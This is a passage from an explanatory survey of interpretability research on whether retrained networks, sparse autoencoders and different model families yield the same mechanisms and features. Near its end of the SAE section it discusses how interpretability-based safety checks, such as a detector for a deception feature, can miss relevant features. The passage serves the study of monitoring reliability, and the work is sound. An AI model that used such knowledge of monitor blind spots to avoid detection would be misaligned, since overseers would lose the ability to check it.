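| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency occurs in more than two runs, but the networks depend on the frequencies they have. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the outputs of the four later networks, the test loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 that uniform guessing would give. When they removed everything else instead, the loss fell slightly.

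A probe for frequency 14 would therefore be useless in the other four networks. Even if two networks share a frequency, the task doesn't force them to represent it along the same direction in activation space, so the probe would probably need new coefficients. The researcher's procedure carries over better than the probe. The researcher can apply a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to a network's output weights to find which frequencies to look for.

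The mechanism also changed within a single run. The main network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then developed the circular mechanism over the next 8,000. Its loss on both training and test examples stayed flat during those 8,000 passes, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a different architecture, a recurrent network. Interventions on the weights confirmed that the network's high accuracy depended on the Fourier frequencies.

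### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Networks can differ in their algorithms as well as their frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both learned to add modulo 59. The standard network used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. The other used what they call the Pizza, which starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

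The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the score for each answer becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the modulus 7 example at frequency 1, a Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. A Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle and their average falls close to the centre. The network compensates with several circles, each of which gives low scores to different pairs. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

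The output scores are good evidence that the two methods differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. But a probe that reads the embeddings couldn't distinguish the networks, because both methods begin with the same circle.

The two networks had different attention, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of a network's design than about the effect of its seed. Zhong and colleagues report that the initial weights can also affect which algorithm a network learns, and that one network often runs several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

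Researchers disagree more sharply about related tasks. The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The ways of shuffling a list form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the modular addition work by asking whether networks learn similar mechanisms across group tasks. They proposed a single algorithm in which a network represents each element as a linear operation, such as a rotation, and combines elements by composing their operations.

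A team led by Dashiell Stander later analysed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and described the mechanism differently. They found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized classes into which a group divides. In arithmetic modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat this finding as refuting the earlier proposal.

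### One description that covers the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and the solutions other researchers found in plain multi-layer perceptrons all implement the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

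That theorem applies only if the modulus has suitable factors, and a prime such as 7 or 113 has none. The researchers therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on a neuron's circle. In the modulus 7 example, the answers with positive scores at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 3 they are 0, 2 and 4, which are adjacent in that network's order. Only 2 is in both sets, so a network that uses both frequencies can find the answer by combining two rough classifications.

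The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network draws m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer's total score beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies would therefore give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score, which fits the three to five frequencies in the runs above. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in trained Clocks, Pizzas and perceptrons.

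Some of the theory's breadth comes from its definitions. A sine wave is positive along an unbroken stretch of its circle, so any neuron that follows one responds to an approximate coset. The main empirical result is that first-layer neurons do follow sine waves across many designs and training settings. Later layers of deep transformers also needed products of waves. The prediction about the number of frequencies is more impressive because it could have failed. The extension to shuffles is still a conjecture, since McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition and relied on Stander's team for the evidence on shuffles.

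Whether retraining gives "the same mechanism" depends on the level of description.

| Level of description | Do separately trained networks match? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | Rarely, even when only the seed differs |
| Steps of the computation | Yes in five runs of one design, but Clocks and Pizzas differ |
| Combining approximate cosets | Yes in the designs tested |
| Answers | Yes |

A probe works at the first of these levels, where the networks match least. A researcher who knows the abstract algorithm knows what kind of structure to expect in a new network, but still has to find that network's own frequencies before reading anything from it.

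### Models that agree in training and differ on new data

All the addition networks learned to give the same answers. On other tasks, two networks can agree on everything that resembles the training data and still follow different rules elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. (The lead author is not the Li who led the Othello-GPT study.) Two rules fit the training data equally well:

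- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: in addition, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string.

Each training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings like ")(", which have equal counts but aren't nested. A model that accepts such a string can't be following the nesting rule.

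The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs with different initial weights or a different order of training examples. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they fell into three groups on the new ones. One group accepted nearly everything, as the equal-count rule requires, and another rejected most strings, as the nesting rule requires. The third group, which had 18 models, accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket.

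The third group can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because the rule gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the models learned to suppress only on familiar data. All 18 models had one layer. They were trained without weight decay, which fits the idea that weight decay removes such circuits.

The clusters are looser than the names of the rules suggest. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, but only 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and only three of those rejected them all. One-layer models never learned nesting, and three-layer models varied most. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the examples often shifted the share of rejected strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

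To predict a model's rule from its internals, the researchers looked at attention from the end-of-string token. In "())(", the third bracket breaks the nesting rule, because two brackets have closed by then and only one has opened. The researchers counted an attention head as hierarchical if its attention separated rule-breaking positions from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They did not use the new strings for this classification.

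Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that did so had the head, so its absence is much less informative. The table gives the AUC for predicting which held-out models fell into the nesting cluster.

| Predictor | Random split of models | Depth and weight decay not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
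| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already seen models trained with the same settings can predict the rule best without looking inside the model. Internal readings become useful when the settings are new, which is the harder and more realistic case, but with an AUC of about 0.75, they still make many errors.

An attention head that predicts the nesting rule may not help the model follow it. Li and colleagues forced the models to spread their attention evenly and tested them again. Models whose heads had consistently attended to rule-breaking positions in the new strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as expected if the heads supported the rule. Models with another kind of hierarchical head, which attends to different positions depending on how the string ends, rejected more of them. This second kind predicts nesting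 about as well as the first but interferes with the rule. On familiar strings, the intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing only those strings would have missed most of the effect.

A second experiment is closer to pure retraining because its 79 language models differed essentially only in their random seed. All of them learned to turn familiar statements into questions perfectly. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", some tended to move the first auxiliary verb ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") and others the main one ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which models tended to move it, with an AUC of 0.76, but disabling those heads changed almost nothing.

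A monitor could still use such signals, but the researchers knew which ones to trust only because they had trained many models and seen which rule each one followed. A developer with a single large model can't check signals this way.

### How many explanations fit one network

Retraining studies compare different networks, but even for a single network with fixed weights, the evidence may not show which mechanism it uses. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards for validity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

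The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. The researchers tried two strategies that people also use on large models.

The first strategy starts by locating circuits, the parts of the network that connect inputs to output. The researchers listed every circuit, ran each one alone, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

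The second strategy begins with an algorithm and tests it by patching. XOR can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Let M stand for "A and B". When only A is true, M is false and the output is true. When A and B are both true, M is true. If certain neurons hold M, then copying their activations from the second case into the first should make the output false, because the formula now gives "true and not true". A proposed location passes if the network agrees with the formula for all 16 pairs of inputs. The researchers tested only two candidate formulas and found 159 perfect matches between parts of a formula and groups of neurons. Both formulas passed, each in more than one place.

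These totals overstate the disagreement because they count some equivalent explanations separately. For example, one circuit in another XOR network has 24 valid labellings. In some, a neuron in the second hidden layer computes OR, and in others it copies its first input. These two gates differ only for a combination of inputs that the previous layer, as labelled there, can never produce.

Other labels for that neuron conflict more seriously. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. A cut-off of 0.777 gives the label "the inputs are not both true", while a cut-off of 0.987 gives "exactly one input is true". These labels conflict because each reduces three levels to yes or no. A description that allowed three values would remove the conflict. McCracken and colleagues similarly found a vocabulary in which Clocks and Pizzas count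 as the same algorithm. But better vocabulary won't remove every ambiguity, because several separate circuits in the XOR network can each perform the whole task.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

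These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem. Language models are trained on far more varied tasks, and the results for several gates suggest that variety helps. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, so when one circuit passes every test, others that nobody looked for may pass too. A related problem is that two sparse autoencoders fitted to the same model can produce different features.

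### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response is to make the standards stricter. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a rival because it had one extra neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including a causal reason for leaving any component out. The tests above check only the neurons that an explanation mentions, so two explanations can pass by describing different parts of the same network. Under the stricter standard, each would also have to account for the other's neurons. Another proposal is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

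The other response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict or control the model. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Li and colleagues take this position, and their hierarchical heads meet the standard to some extent, since the heads help predict what a model will do with strings it has never seen.

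Comparing predictions with a network's outputs can help choose between explanations only when the explanations disagree about some input. In the bracket task, the output for a single string such as ")(" is evidence against one rule or the other. XOR has only four basic inputs, and every remaining explanation gives the right output for all of them, so only further interventions inside the network could distinguish between these explanations. A developer who wants to predict a model's behavior on new inputs can treat explanations that always predict the same output as interchangeable, but one who plans to edit the model can't, because two circuits with identical outputs may require changes to different neurons.

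## Sparse autoencoder features fitted with different random seeds

Researchers could count the valid explanations of the XOR network only because it was tiny. For a language model, a check that takes less computation is to run the same tool twice and compare the results. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit this check because their training starts from random numbers. The language model stays fixed, so a difference between two SAEs can't come from a change in the model.

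The result matters most to people who want a complete list of a model's concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope that such a list would let researchers check that "a model will never lie". That check works only if fitting the autoencoder again with a different random seed produces the same list.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

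An SAE takes one activation vector x from the model and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder, in the first line, gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each column of W_dec by its feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the model's activation space. Training adjusts both to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features,

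L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S is the penalty and λ its weight.

The function σ differs between designs. ReLU SAEs set negative strengths to zero and use the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty) as S. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths for each token, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set strengths below it to zero.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one fit has no relation to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the direction of their vectors. They usually count two features as the same if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. One matching rule pairs each feature in the first fit with its nearest neighbour in the second, even if that neighbour is already paired with another feature. A stricter rule uses the Hungarian algorithm,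 which pairs the features one to one so that their average similarity is as high as possible.

### Two accurate dictionaries with no feature in common

Suppose a model's activations vary only within a plane. One SAE learns feature directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every point in the plane lies along one of each SAE's directions or between two neighbouring ones, so both SAEs can reconstruct it exactly with at most two features.

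| Activation | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × a₁ | 1 × b₁ + 1 × b₃ |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 1 × a₁ + 1 × a₂ | 1 × b₁ |
| (0, 1) | 0.58 × a₁ + 1.15 × a₂ | 1.15 × b₁ + 0.58 × b₂ |

The direction a₁ is 60 degrees from b₁ and b₃, a cosine of 0.5, and points opposite to b₂. Opposite directions don't match, because an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Every feature's best match therefore has a cosine of 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher would report that the dictionaries have no features in common, although both describe the same plane perfectly.

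If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, the two dictionaries have the same average loss, and the seed determines which one the SAE learns. If most activations lie along a₁, a₂ and a₃, an L1 penalty is lower for the first dictionary, which reconstructs (1, 0) with a total strength of 1 instead of 2. But a TopK SAE with k = 2 still has the same loss with either dictionary, since both stay within the limit of two features. This may be one reason TopK SAEs depend more on their seed.

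### Changing only the seed

Braun, Taylor and colleagues reported a reassuring early result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that different seeds led to similar features. They also trained SAEs only to preserve the model's output, without reconstructing its activations. Those SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next, so many sets of features must be able to produce nearly the same output.

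Paulo and Belrose tested TopK SAEs with a stricter criterion. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared only if it was matched to the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both vectors. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one MLP in the small open model Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

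Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different random seeds and found that about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the trend better than one that falls to zero.

The overlap was also lower with more features or a higher k, and higher with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why Braun and colleagues had found good agreement.

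Starting SAEs from the same seed can make their features seem to agree more than they do. One team matched features from one layer to the next in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect the matches depended on this.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

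A researcher must also choose how many features the dictionary has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They fitted eight SAEs to layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

SAE stitching moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding features with no close neighbour in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, which means that they added information it lacked. Adding features that did have a close neighbour usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

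Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close neighbour in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours is only about 0.3. SAEs of different sizes also start from different random values, so the seed may account for some of these gaps. But adding the features to the smaller dictionary reduced the error, so that dictionary was still missing something.

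Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can learn a single feature for a combination of concepts. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine features, one for each combination, and use just one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though "blue square" isn't a basic concept.

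To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the feature's own description out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat the largest dictionary as the most fundamental.

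### Features that nearly always return

A comparison of two fits can't show whether a missing feature turns up rarely or just happened to be absent once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. All of them saw the same activations in the same order, so only their starting values differed. The researchers chose one SAE as the reference and gave each of its features a reappearance rate,

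p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95,

where a match is any feature whose decoder vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. The average rate was about 0.75.

That average combines features that reappeared at very different rates. Between 45% and 52% of them, depending on the comparison, were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 8% to 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The rest, roughly four in ten, fell in between.

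Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones.

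To test how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked some of them by setting their strengths to zero, put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-2, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. Rarity can't explain this, because four unstable features are together active more often than one stable feature (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%).

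### What the unstable features have in common

Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another fit, but unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every fit. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors, and the classifier worked almost as well on another SAE's features. The main directions that summarised one SAE's unstable features also summarised those of other SAEs. Similarly, in the plane example, a₁, a₂ and a₃ span the same plane as b₁, b₂ and b₃.

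The unstable features effectively spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. Two subspaces of 450 to 500 dimensions would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier is clearer evidence than the overlap that the unstable features occupy a reproducible region.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

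Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low rate. Even with only four evenly spaced directions, every other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine is at least 0.71, which counts as a match. Twenty directions spread around the plane would nearly always have a match. The SAEs must have put few features in the plane or mixed in directions from outside it. In hundreds of dimensions, two sets of directions can fail to match much more easily. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

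With more training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a bigger difference, as the table shows for layer 7 of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
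| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct the activations less accurately for the same number of active features. That trade-off doesn't fully account for their stability, because the SAEs in the second ReLU row and the first TopK row explain almost the same amount of variance but differ considerably in stability.

### Why 75% and 30% are not comparable

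An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that two SAEs share about 75% of their features on average. Paulo and Belrose found only 30%, but they measured something different.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | An MLP | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Pairing | One to one | Nearest neighbour |
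| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |

Both teams tried the alternative pairing rule and found that it made little difference. Requiring the encoder vectors to match, however, can sharply reduce the share of features that have a partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48.3% of the features had a partner when only the decoder vectors had to match, but 1.7% did when the encoder vectors had to match as well.

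The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds in Pythia. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of features, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at one layer of Pythia but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at one layer of GPT-2. They also found few unstable features in Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model than GPT-2, so the gap between 75% and 30% isn't evidence that SAEs become less reliable as models grow.

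### Plausible labels for a random network

A convincing label doesn't show that a feature will reappear in an SAE trained with a different random seed. Researchers usually have a language model write the label from passages where the feature is active. They then score the label by how accurately a model can use it to predict where else the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases whose label scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average similarity of only 0.10.

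Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then applied the same kind of scoring to both. The trained and random versions of the largest model had very similar label scores. The gap was wider for the smallest model.

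The activations of a network with random weights still contain information about the current token, much as the untrained Othello network's activations contained information about which squares the players had used. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a label that names the word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues tested this by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the vector no longer identified the token. The label scores then fell to about chance.

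Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find anything extra in a trained model.

Refitting SAEs with different random seeds does reveal the difference between a trained model and one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many feature labels still scored well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply.

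### Making the dictionaries agree

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to the SAE's loss,

λ_w(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²).

They tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M with three seeds, using the strict rule that both vectors must match. Among the features that survived training, the proportion shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Much of this gain may come from the smaller dictionary. With k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived the penalty. About 35% of 1,699 is roughly 600 features, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

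They also report that steering with a feature changed the model's text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But they left out 115 of the 300 surviving features they sampled because those features got no valid label. Counting the omitted trials as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from many SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared at the highest rates, then trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, though it did slightly worse on two tests of whether changing selected features affects only the intended concept.

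Pooling avoids the trade-off between stability and accuracy, but a developer has to fit the autoencoder several times. During the final training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often across seeds. This suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction, even though masking any one of them does little harm.

A third approach, archetypal SAEs, ties each dictionary entry to representative points in the training data, so the dictionary depends less on the seed. Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on activations from text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction, so its benefits for language models remain unproven.

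### What agreement between fits says about the model

A feature found with one random seed may be missing with another because it is only one of many arbitrary ways to divide up a region of activation space that the model uses consistently. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the model's own states are unstable.

A feature that returns in nearly every fit is stronger evidence about the model. It appears in SAEs with different starting points, and the comparison with the random GPT-2 suggests that such features depend largely on what the model has learned. The masking experiment also indicates that, as a group, they carry information the model uses to predict text. But every fit has the same objective, so the same error can appear in all of them. If the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", the combined feature could return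 every time even if the model doesn't process it as a unit. A feature that always returns can also change its meaning during a conversation or stop working after the developer updates the model.

The greatest risk for a safety check is that the SAE misses a relevant feature. Suppose that a feature for deception appears in 30% of fits. A developer who trains one SAE has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who trains five still has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Anyone with known examples of a specific concept can instead train a linear probe directly on the activations. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large 2025 comparison in which probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over strong methods that used the raw activations.

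## Representations compared across model families and architectures

Repeated fits of a sparse autoencoder all describe the same language model, but developers also move between model families, such as Llama and Gemma, and sometimes between architectures. If different models represent the same things in related ways, a researcher could convert an existing tool instead of building a new one. A mathematical result gives conditions under which this must work for a model's last layer. Researchers still dispute the measurements used to test whether it works more widely.

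### What identical outputs imply

A language model finishes by comparing its last-layer activation with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. If f(x) is the activation after the text x, and g(y) is the output vector for token y, the probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

GPT-2, BERT and many image classifiers compute their output probabilities as a softmax of dot products. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input, their activations differ only by an invertible linear map, f′(x) = A f(x), which another linear map can undo.

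The proof is short. For any two tokens y₁ and y₂, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x),

because the denominators cancel. Models with identical probabilities agree on this number for every text, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation that connects f′(x) with f(x). If the activations have M numbers, M independent equations are enough to solve for f′(x). The theorem therefore needs a diversity condition, which requires M pairs of tokens whose differences in output vectors are linearly independent. Language models meet it easily. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

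Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The second model below applies the map (a, b) → (a + b, b) to every activation and adjusts its output vectors to compensate.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after some text | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Output vector for "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Output vector for "dog" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output vector for "fish" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
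| Scores for the three words | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

A probe with coefficients (1, −1) gives a score of 1 on the first model. The same coefficients wrongly give 2 on the second model, but the converted coefficients (1, −2) give 1. The converted probe matches the original on every other text too, because activations (a, b) in the first model correspond to (a + b, b) in the second, and (a + b) − 2b = a − b.

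Both models therefore hold the same content in different coordinates, and any property that a linear probe can read from the last layer of one is equally readable in the last layer of the other. But the theorem doesn't supply the map between the two, which a researcher would have to estimate by running both models on the same texts. It also doesn't apply to the middle layers, where most probes are used. And it can't show that a probe is labeled correctly, because a probe labeled "truth" that actually tracks popularity in one model will also track popularity in the other.

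Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a similarity score unaffected by linear transformations of the representations. The models' last layers were much more alike than any of the three earlier layers tested, as the theory would suggest. But the theorem covers only models with identical outputs, which these four don't have, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

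### When outputs are only nearly identical

Two separately trained models never produce exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar activations. They measured the difference in outputs with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

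The construction moves whole groups of activations around. Suppose there are four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a model's output vectors for them point east, north, west and south. Each activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector of the token that should come next. In a second model, the output vectors for B and C are swapped, and the activations move with them. No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the vectors for A and C are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

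If every output vector has length 10, both models give the right token a probability of about 99.99%. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the wrong tokens, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. Lengthening the output vectors brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the activations. The exact theorem avoids this problem only because it requires even the smallest probabilities to be equal in both models.

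Nielsen and colleagues found that some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, had dissimilar representations although they performed about equally well. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on the logarithms of the models' output probabilities, and proved that closeness in this distance guarantees similar representations.

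The construction requires models that put almost all their probability on one answer for every input. Good image classifiers fit this requirement better than language models, which often have to divide their probability among several plausible next words. A language model's outputs may therefore constrain its activations more tightly, but how tightly has to be measured.

### Two ways to measure similarity

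Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs and comparing how the resulting activations relate to one another within each model. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the models' coordinates differ and their widths may too.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) begins by shifting each model's activations so that their average is zero. It then makes a table K for each model, in which the entry K(i, j) is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. The score is

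CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)²),

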